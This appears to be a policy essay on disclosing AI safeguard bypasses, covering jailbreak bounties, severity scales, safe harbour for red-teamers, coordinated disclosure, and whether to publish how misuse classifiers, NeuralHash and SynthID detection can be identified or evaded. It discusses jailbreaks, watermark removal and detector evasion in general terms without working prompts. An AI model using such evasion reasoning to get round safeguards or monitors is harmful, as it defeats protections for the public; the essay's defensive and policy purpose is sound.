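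AI companies both receive and submit these reports. NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* describes how the security company Hacktron AI got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and from there reached internal code. Hacktron reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, and OpenAI fixed them and paid $6,500.

Anthropic is shortening its deadlines for flaws it reports in other people's software, starting with reports sent in January 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

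| Anthropic's deadline | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a serious flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Going to an outside coordinator if nobody answers | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's reason for the shorter deadline is that AI models increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a private report no longer keeps a flaw secret for long. As a hypothetical example, if the chance that someone else finds a flaw is 0.1% a day, the chance that it is found within 90 days is below 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance is about 60% within 90 days and 26% within 30. The shorter deadline protects users only if vendors also repair flaws faster, and Anthropic will negotiate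 longer periods for software that is hard to update.

### What changes with a jailbreak

Developers often can't say when they have fixed a reported jailbreak, because variants of it may still work after they retrain the guardrail. Google has argued that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because repairs take long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Either way, the researcher and the developer need to agree early on what counts as fixed. They could, for example, require that fewer than 5 of 100 new variants succeed.

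AI outputs also vary, so a real jailbreak may fail when the developer tries to reproduce it. If a method works 20% of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then close the report. In its Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI accepts reports of text that hijacks another user's AI agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule saves staff time, but an attack that works 20% of the time could still hijack 200 of 1,000 agents. Variation also makes repairs harder to confirm, because such an attack would have to fail 14 times in a row before the developer could be 95% confident that its success rate had fallen below 20%.

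The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, describes universal jailbreaks in frontier systems as coordination problems rather than flaws of a single vendor. If one developer fixes its model and announces how, attackers may learn what to try on the others.

The evidence can be dangerous. The researcher can prove the bank's flaw with two test accounts, but the obvious way to prove that a chatbot explains how to build a weapon is to include the explanation. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, redacted screenshots of this kind in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. A safer report would describe the method and let the developer reproduce the answers on its own computers. But this works only if the developer responds, and a method described in enough detail to reproduce the answers is dangerous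 if it leaks.

### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Software companies have had decades to agree on how to rate flaws, but AI developers are only starting to. The lack of a common scale mattered in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, days after its launch, because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and found that less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack.

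Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), which it is developing with other companies. The scale combines scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the method

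A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the rating is lower than it would have been in December 2021, before any tool could find it. The developer can raise the calculated rating, for instance if no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

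The fourth score, for discoverability, is 0 for a method that took months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the maximum for a public one. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger. But if a developer handles reports in order of severity, researchers who report privately may wait longer for a repair than those who post on social media. The developer could avoid this by also rating each private report as if the method were already public.

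### The NCSC and AISI proposal

The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the NCSC, explores how far cybersecurity's approach to disclosure can help with AI safeguards. The two bodies see public programmes as a way to keep safeguards effective after release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They call the two types of programme Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes, according to Professional Security. A disclosure programme has to provide a way to submit reports but doesn't have to pay for them.

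The proposal adapts the NCSC's existing toolkit and draws on AISI's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. The two bodies say developers should have basic security practices in place before inviting reports, since they might otherwise mishandle them. They also warn about the resources that triage requires.

An invented example shows how much staff time triage could take. If a developer receives 600 reports a month and spends half an hour on each, triage takes 300 hours, or about two full-time jobs. If 12 of the reports describe real jailbreaks, that is 25 hours of triage for each real one, before anyone starts on a repair. Reports about biology need specialists, who cost more. Some software projects have already found the burden too great. One of them, curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many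 unreliable reports, some of them AI-generated, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*.

Developers can shift some of this work to the finder. In its bounty program for ordinary security flaws, OpenAI can add 15% to a reward if the finder supplies a reproducible demonstration. A developer could also ask for reproducible demonstrations of jailbreaks, including the number of attempts and successes, provided the finder doesn't have to store the harmful answers.

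*Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) discusses how open a disclosure programme should be and which incentives it needs. An open programme attracts more finders but also more unhelpful reports, while a closed one is easier to run but leaves most people who stumble on a jailbreak with nowhere to report it.

### Safe harbour for researchers

Researchers who test safeguards usually have to break the developer's rules, which prohibit asking for harmful content. They risk losing their accounts and, in principle, being sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argue that these risks discourage independent research in the public interest. They propose that developers make two voluntary commitments.

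Under a **legal safe harbour**, a company promises not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow established disclosure practices. Under a **technical safe harbour**, it promises not to close their accounts for this work. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Otherwise, researchers can't rely on the promise, because the company may withdraw it after seeing embarrassing results. Under their policies at the time, Meta and Anthropic were each the only judge.

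In its security bounty policy of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith, but it still reserves that judgement for its "sole determination". It generally presumes good faith if researchers follow its published rules, which is more predictable than an unexplained decision. The promise doesn't cover account bans, and the programme excludes jailbreaks. Researchers can report jailbreaks by email instead, but Anthropic doesn't clearly extend the legal promise to those reports. According to the website Liora, which cites another outlet, OpenAI also has a safe harbour for good-faith research within the scope of its security bounty.

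A technical safe harbour is harder to grant than a legal one, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher after being banned. Having researchers register before testing would help. Anthropic already requires participants in its security bounty to use an email address tied to their account on HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme. A company could exempt registered accounts from automatic bans while still monitoring them.

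Safe harbour does not yet matter at many companies because they have no channel for reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found that 36% of 264 vendors had none, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Among the largest developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

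### The bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks that produce dangerous biological information. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 but does not pay for them. The table draws on Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's account of the confidentiality terms and the cyber programme.

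| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and later models | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Highest reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| Confidentiality | Agreement covers even repaired jailbreaks | Agreement covers prompts, answers, findings and communications | No agreement, but the finder coordinates the timing of publication |
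| What participants get | Test questions and free access to the current model and classifiers | A predefined biosafety challenge | A public list of what the classifiers should block |

Neither company's description of its biology programme includes a promise not to sue. Accepted participants have permission to test, which should protect them while they stay within the rules, but someone who finds a jailbreak by chance has no such permission.

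Neither company promises to give participants in these biology programmes the design documents or classifier scores that government testers received. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal details about its classifiers, so they may learn some, but its programme description lists only the questions and access they receive. Participants therefore test under conditions closer to an ordinary attacker's than the government testers did.

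OpenAI also runs a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays up to $7,500, according to Arghire, a journalist at SecurityWeek. The program excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of other ways around safeguards, such as methods for evading account bans.

*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the new maximum for exceptional critical findings of ordinary security flaws. This is more than three times OpenAI's top reward for a biological jailbreak, so a researcher with both skills may prefer to look for software flaws. Bounty terms can also discourage people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), since replaced, offered the full $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to answer all five questions. Someone who spent a month on a different method and finished second could not count on any payment.

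### Confidentiality and public accountability

A confidentiality agreement can keep a jailbreak from attackers while the developer fixes it. But Anthropic's agreement for the biology bounty also covers jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless Anthropic consents to publication, so the public can't find out how many jailbreaks participants found or how long the fixes took. Developers also grade the reports themselves, and a company that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to give reports low grades.

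Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Both authors test AI models and would benefit from better terms, but they quote wording that readers can check. They also argue that Anthropic opened its cyber channel because of government pressure after the Fable 5 incident, not because cyber jailbreaks are less serious.

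Part of the difference may be better justified. Instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer repairs the chatbot, whereas software owners can patch a vulnerability that a jailbroken model found. This is a reason to keep the harmful answers secret permanently, but not to hide that a jailbreak existed, when the developer learned of it or how long the repair took.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential, but allow researchers to describe a flaw in general terms once it is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also exempt reports to governments and other affected developers, and let an independent expert hear appeals about how severe a flaw is. Without these changes, researchers who refuse to sign the current agreements may publish immediately, leaving developers no time to fix the flaw.

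Even Anthropic's more open security policy gives the company some control over timing. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. It also points them to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines. An older version of those guidelines, quoted by SecurityWeek, lets finders publish as a last resort after 180 days without a timeline. If Anthropic doesn't answer a request for confirmation, the finder may not know which rule applies.

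### Telling the other developers

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models can report it to each developer separately, but an agreement with the first may prevent them from telling the others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the biology bounties unclear on whether researchers may tell other developers. Anthropic's security policy explicitly allows researchers to report similar flaws to other organisations.

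Developers can also share information about ways around safeguards under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one company will reach the others.

In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale, notify every affected developer at once and publish statistics. An early step is FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at several US universities released in July 2026. It sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, but still depends on developers choosing to respond. A clearinghouse would hold unrepaired jailbreaks, which would attract thieves, so it should delete the working details once nobody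 needs them for testing.

### A timeline for three developers

Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes chatbots from three companies, A, B and C, write fake bank emails. She contacts a coordinator before joining any bounty program, because a confidentiality agreement with A might stop her from telling B and C.

| Day | What happens | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher reports the method | The coordinator gets the method, the product versions and her success rates, but no finished emails |
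| 2 | The coordinator confirms that all three products are affected | A, B and C get the full method on the same day, and a government institute gets a summary with a severity rating |
| 7 | A and B reproduce the jailbreak, but C sees 20 failures in 20 attempts | C tells the coordinator, who asks for 100 attempts, and 9 of them succeed |
| 10 | All parties agree on publication on day 45 and on a test for the repairs | The researcher learns the date and the test |
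| 14 | A repairs its product | Only the coordinator, the researcher, B and C learn of the repair, since an announcement could help attackers find the method |
| 30 | B repairs its product | The same group learns of the repair |
| 40 | C asks for more time and limits the affected feature meanwhile | The coordinator moves publication to day 60 and tells everyone why |
| 55 | C finishes its repair, and the coordinator tests all three | Business customers learn which versions are safer and when the report will appear |
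| 60 | The coordinator and the researcher publish | The public gets the report, without the working method |

C could easily have dismissed the report on day 7. If the method works 10% of the time, there is about a 12% chance that 20 attempts will all fail.

The public report names the three products and the researcher, and describes the harm and its severity rating. It gives the dates of the report and each repair, and explains why C received 15 extra days. It also includes test results showing that the original method now fails on all three products, but new variants still work in 2 of 100 attempts on A, 3 on B and 4 on C. Businesses can use these results to decide whether they need further protection. The report omits the prompts, the fake emails and the successful variants.

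If someone posts the method online on day 20, waiting until day 60 no longer protects anyone. The coordinator should then publish a warning within days that names the affected products, even though B and C have no fix yet.

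## Whether to publish methods of detection

The coordinator's report on the fake-email jailbreak leaves out the working method because attackers could use it. Methods of detection raise a similar question, but "detection" can mean two things. In misuse detection, a developer spots people who are using its system to cause harm. In safeguard identification, outsiders find out which safeguards a system runs. Publishing a method of misuse detection can help people evade it, while publishing a method of safeguard identification can help them choose an attack. Developers can decide what to reveal about their own classifiers, but they can't stop a researcher from publishing a way to identify them.

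### A classifier for nuclear weapons questions

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that flags conversations about developing nuclear weapons. It built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, and with the department's national laboratories.

NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, prepared at a classification level that allowed sharing. Testing the classifier that sorts these conversations was harder, because the NNSA couldn't reveal classified information and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated artificial prompts from NNSA examples, and the agency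 checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't state. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. If there were exactly 300, about 81 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

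That uncertainty matters because real conversations about nuclear weapons are mostly harmless. If a chatbot had 10,000 harmless conversations on the subject and 10 harmful ones (invented numbers), a false-positive rate of 3.6% would produce 360 false alarms alongside 9 or 10 real ones, while a rate of 0.1% would produce 10 false alarms. When Anthropic ran the classifier on real traffic during a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about current events. A later step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

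Anthropic also describes an unplanned blind test. Some of its red teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent.

On the five-step scale, Anthropic disclosed the classifier's existence, coverage and measured performance, and outlined how it was developed. It described the indicators without listing them, and gave no threshold. It also said that the classifier monitors "a percentage of Claude traffic" but didn't give the percentage. Withholding that figure is useful because an attacker could use it to estimate the chance of avoiding detection. If the classifier checked 10% of conversations at random, someone who had five harmful conversations would have a 59% chance that none of them were checked. If it checked half, the chance would be 3%.

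Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. It didn't specify what the Forum's members would receive that the public would not. They may have received the indicators and test prompts, or only a fuller account of the process. The NNSA would presumably have a say in what was shared, since clearing a list of indicators for one company doesn't necessarily clear it for competitors.

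Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her conclusion is too strong if a model can help a weapons programme by explaining and organising public information. But the published error rates aren't evidence against her argument, because they measure how well the classifier sorts conversations, not how much harm the flagged ones could have done. The results of the NNSA's year of red-teaming might be, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't include them. A developer can therefore publish good performance figures without publishing evidence that the safeguard is needed.

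### Apple's NeuralHash

Apple gave outsiders far more to examine, partly by accident. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. A neural network called NeuralHash would turn each photo into a short fingerprint that was supposed to stay the same even if someone resized or compressed the photo. Apple published technical descriptions of the system and said it would examine an account only after about 30 matches.

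Within about two weeks, outsiders studying a version of NeuralHash already in Apple's software had produced two visibly different images with the same fingerprint, so an innocent picture could match a prohibited one. Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that a second, secret matching system on its servers would check any matches before a person reviewed them.

The threshold of 30 protected well against accidental matches, because an innocent user was very unlikely to have that many. It protected much less against deliberate ones, since someone who can make one false match can probably make 30 and send them to a victim. Treating deliberate matches as independent is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards that don't fail independently.

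Scrutiny exposed the flaw before launch, so it harmed no users. Apple postponed the system in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. The flaw was probably not the main reason, because privacy groups objected to any scanning of photos on people's own phones, however accurate.

Apple couldn't have kept NeuralHash secret for long, because the detector had to be on customers' phones, where outsiders could examine it. Anthropic's nuclear classifier runs on servers, so outsiders can study it only by sending it conversations. Apple's plan combined the two arrangements, with a first check on the phone and a second on its servers that outsiders couldn't examine. If the second check worked as Apple said, an attacker who had learned to fool the first would still have had to fool a system they had never seen. But the public had only Apple's word for how well the second check worked.

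### Who can check for a watermark

A watermark in AI-generated content is a signal that software can detect but people don't notice. Google's version, SynthID, dates from 2023, and OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao now use it too. A public detector lets a newspaper reader check whether a picture came from one of these companies' AI tools. It also lets someone trying to remove the watermark check whether they have succeeded.

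Google at first limited its detector to certain professionals, then opened it to everyone in 2026. *SynthID Detector*, the 2025 launch announcement, invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waitlist. Google's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* later limited access to active journalists and verification professionals with a corporate email address, and cited the security of SynthID as a reason for one of its account requirements. Engadget's *Google's AI detection website is now available* reports that the open version is free but requires users to log in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account. According to Wprost's *Sprawdzisz, czy zdjęcie stworzyła AI. Google udostępnia wszystkim SynthID Detector*, a Polish news report, each user gets about 10 checks a day, a limit that Google says is meant to make it harder to test ways of removing watermarks.

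| | Detector in 2025 | Detector now |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Early testers, then approved professionals | Anyone with a suitable account |
| What it checks | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| What the result shows | Whether there is a watermark, and which parts of the content probably carry it | Whether there is a watermark |
| Daily limit | None mentioned in the launch announcement | About 10 checks |

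Google's watermark detector gave users less detail as Google opened it to more people. The 2025 version highlighted the parts of a picture most likely to contain the watermark, which would help a journalist examining a retouched photograph but would help someone trying to evade detection even more. According to Wprost, the public version reports only whether it detected a watermark.

The daily limit helps more when the watermark is harder to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to remove it has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. An evader with 10 checks a day then has an 89% chance of finding a clean copy on the first day, so the limit hardly matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance, the evader has about a 10% chance on any one day and needs 10 days on average. But with 20 accounts, the chance rises to 87% a day. The limit, like a ban, therefore works only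 if it is hard to open new accounts.

A limit on one website that checks for a watermark doesn't constrain an evader much unless other places that check for the same watermark have limits too, since the evader may be able to use those instead. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that the Gemini app, Google Search and Chrome can all look for the SynthID watermark. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Google opened image checks in Gemini to everyone while it was still testing its separate detector with journalists. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, describes a similar verification tool from OpenAI, which has adopted SynthID for its own content.

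The SynthID detector's main weakness for ordinary users is that it can miss AI-generated content. It can't recognise content from companies that don't use SynthID, and heavy compression or editing can weaken the watermark. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes the detector site's warning that "no signal is completely robust". A reader who treats "not detected" as proof that a person took a photograph may be worse off than one who never checked. Publishing these limits helps readers a good deal and gives evaders little information they wouldn't expect.

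### What the EU asks of detectors

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026 and to older ones since December 2, according to *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is separate from the Code for general-purpose models, sets out one way to comply. It is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show that they meet the law in some other way. Hamit (2026) counts about 190 signatories by the end of July, including Google, in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*.

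Under the Code, a signatory must provide a free detector for its own markings, and the public must be able to use it if they may see the content. The provider can publish a specification from which others build a detector, release software, or run the detector as an online service. Releasing software helps an evader much more than running a service does, because someone with the software can make a million checks at home without anyone noticing, while a service can limit and record checks.

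The Code also requires providers to protect access with good cybersecurity practices where uncontrolled access could compromise the marking technique or its detector. A daily limit on ordinary users seems compatible with this. But the Code guarantees free access with no limit on volume to certain groups, including the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society organisations. A fact-checker with 60 suspicious images would need six days under SynthID's reported public limit. As a signatory, Google would need to offer such users another route.

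The Code lets providers restrict two kinds of detector to verified experts:

- Detectors for watermarks in ordinary text, which carries watermarks less reliably than images do. Providers still have to watermark text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
- Forensic detectors, which try to recognise a system's output after someone has removed its markings. The Code doesn't require these, because the technology wasn't mature enough when the Commission published the Code.

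These restrictions exist mainly because unreliable results could mislead people, such as a teacher who accuses a student based on a weak signal. The restriction on text detectors has to end once better detectors become standard. A provider that wanted to keep a reliable detector private to make evasion harder would have to rely on the security clause instead.

Some of a provider's duties help evaders as well as users. Its detector must show, where feasible, whether it found a watermark, signed metadata (information attached to the file) or something else. This helps a journalist judge how strong the evidence is, but it also shows an evader which marking is left.

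Checking content for watermarks will also become easier for both attackers and auditors. By February 2, 2027, signatories to the Code must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each provider's tool in turn. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the ways to do this, including a shared detector run by a group of companies and a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, but the final Code makes it one option among several.

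### How the two identification studies came out

Researchers who publish ways to identify safeguards face a different choice, because they describe a weakness in other people's systems. The two studies of guardrail identification both reported perfect accuracy on their main tests, but they handled publication differently.

Yang and colleagues published their full method and code. In their discussion of ethics, they acknowledge that identifying a guardrail can help attackers, and they call for guardrails that are harder to identify and circumvent. They add that guardrail makers could use the method to detect unauthorised copies of their work. In that discussion, they do not mention notifying the makers of the guardrails they tested.

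Hackett and Garraghan released a paper, and Mindgard published an article that explains the method in general terms and links to the paper. The article doesn't mention releasing code or notifying the makers of the nine guardrail systems in the study. Without code, a reader has to rebuild the tool, which takes time and some skill. Mindgard sells guardrail testing, so it would have a commercial reason to keep its code private even if publishing it carried no risk.

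Neither study's findings depended on attacking a company's live product. Yang and colleagues used their own test systems, so they had no particular operator to warn. The businesses most affected are those that run the guardrails, and nobody has a list of them. The guardrails' makers could have passed on a warning, as software vendors do, with little effort from the researchers.

A warning would have been less useful than one about an ordinary software flaw, however, because there is no simple way to stop a guardrail from being identified. An operator could make all refusals look alike, but business customers would then not know why a request failed, and auditors would find it harder to check from outside which guardrail a product runs.

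Releasing code therefore seems easier to defend for the guardrails that Yang and colleagues studied than for a secret detector like Anthropic's. Anyone can already download these guardrails, and their makers can use the same code to test whether a new version is harder to identify. If a researcher built a similar tool to reconstruct the nuclear classifier's indicators, mainly the NNSA and Anthropic could use it for defence, and the researcher could give it to them privately.

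### Which customs are written down

Three customs recur in these cases, although few rules require them.

Developers tend to publish a detector's performance before its settings, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier. This order is sensible because customers need the error rates more than attackers do. But it is only a habit, since California's SB 53 lets developers redact either kind of information for safety reasons, and they often publish neither. Apple, by contrast, published its threshold of 30 matches before launch. It had good reason to, because it was asking people to accept a scanner on their own phones, and they wanted to know what would trigger a review.

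Developers also share the signals behind a detector only with people who can act on them. Some of the rules for this are written, such as the secrecy law that binds the NNSA and the EU Code's provision on which experts must have access to a restricted text detector. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information under a voluntary agreement. In the model of strategic classification, a signal that people can easily change loses much of its value once they know about it, which is a reason to limit sharing. Practice still varies. Google extended access to its detector from approved journalists to everyone, which it could do because users get an answer without learning what the detector looks for.

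People who know how to defeat a detector often withhold the details until a replacement is ready. Coordinated disclosure policies formalise a version of this practice, usually with a deadline. Under a related rule in the EU Code, a provider may retire a detector only if it supplies another that works at least as well and also recognises older content. If the provider closes down and offers no replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities in confidence. These provisions keep detection working, but they don't cover when anyone may publish how the old detector worked.

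Waiting for a replacement before publishing may not be enough for watermarks. Google says SynthID has marked more than 180 billion images and videos, according to Wprost. If Google introduced a new watermark and published the details of the old one, evaders could use those details on everything marked so far. The nuclear indicators might never be safe to publish either. Anthropic can retrain its classifier, but if the indicators reflect what a weapons programme needs to know, a new classifier will have to rely on much the same ones. The identification studies, by contrast, appeared before any harder-to-identify guardrails were ready to replace the ones they exposed.

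### Defenders outside the large companies

The strongest objection to these customs is that they protect companies that already have good detectors and leave everyone else without the knowledge to build one. Anthropic presents its work with the NNSA as a blueprint for "any AI developer", but following it would require a partnership with the agency. A start-up with 12 employees is unlikely to get a year of red-teaming from government nuclear specialists, and a company outside the United States may have even less chance. The Forum's members are all large developers.

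Google's early rules for its detector show how restriction can exclude people with a legitimate need. A freelance journalist using a personal email address didn't qualify, whatever their experience, while an employee of a large broadcaster did. Once Google added image checks to the Gemini app, the freelancer could use those, but they didn't give the detailed results approved professionals received.

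An example with invented numbers shows when publication would do more good than harm. Suppose 100 people try to misuse chatbots, 60 on large companies' products and 40 on small companies' products. While the detection method is secret, the large companies stop 95% of attempts and the small ones stop none, so 43 people succeed. After publication, the small companies build detectors that stop half of the attempts, but attackers also learn to avoid the large companies' detectors. Fewer people succeed than before if the large companies still stop more than 37 of their 60.

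| Share of attempts that large companies stop after publication | Successes on large products | Successes on small products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 70% | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 |

Publication reduces misuse in this example as long as the large companies still stop at least 62% of attempts. The case for publishing is stronger if attackers can switch products, because all 100 would then choose the small companies' undefended products while the method was secret, and all would succeed.

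The example counts every success equally, which favours publication. If the small companies' models are much worse at answering questions about weapons, an attacker who switches to one gets much less help. That is a good reason to keep the nuclear indicators secret while only a few developers have models that could seriously help. It is a weaker reason to keep the indicators for fake bank emails secret, because a small model can write those emails nearly as well as a large one. This is also where small operators would gain most from knowing what large operators look for.

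Small operators can also use a detector without learning how it works. The EU Code allows providers to rely on other companies' detectors, and a consortium that builds a shared one must let others use it, including small firms. A large developer could likewise offer its misuse classifier as a service that returns a result for each conversation. Attackers would sign up too, so the developer would need to check who its customers are and limit how fast new ones can send requests. The furniture shop could pass those checks with a business registration and a few months of ordinary sales, and then use a fraud detector it could never have built itself.
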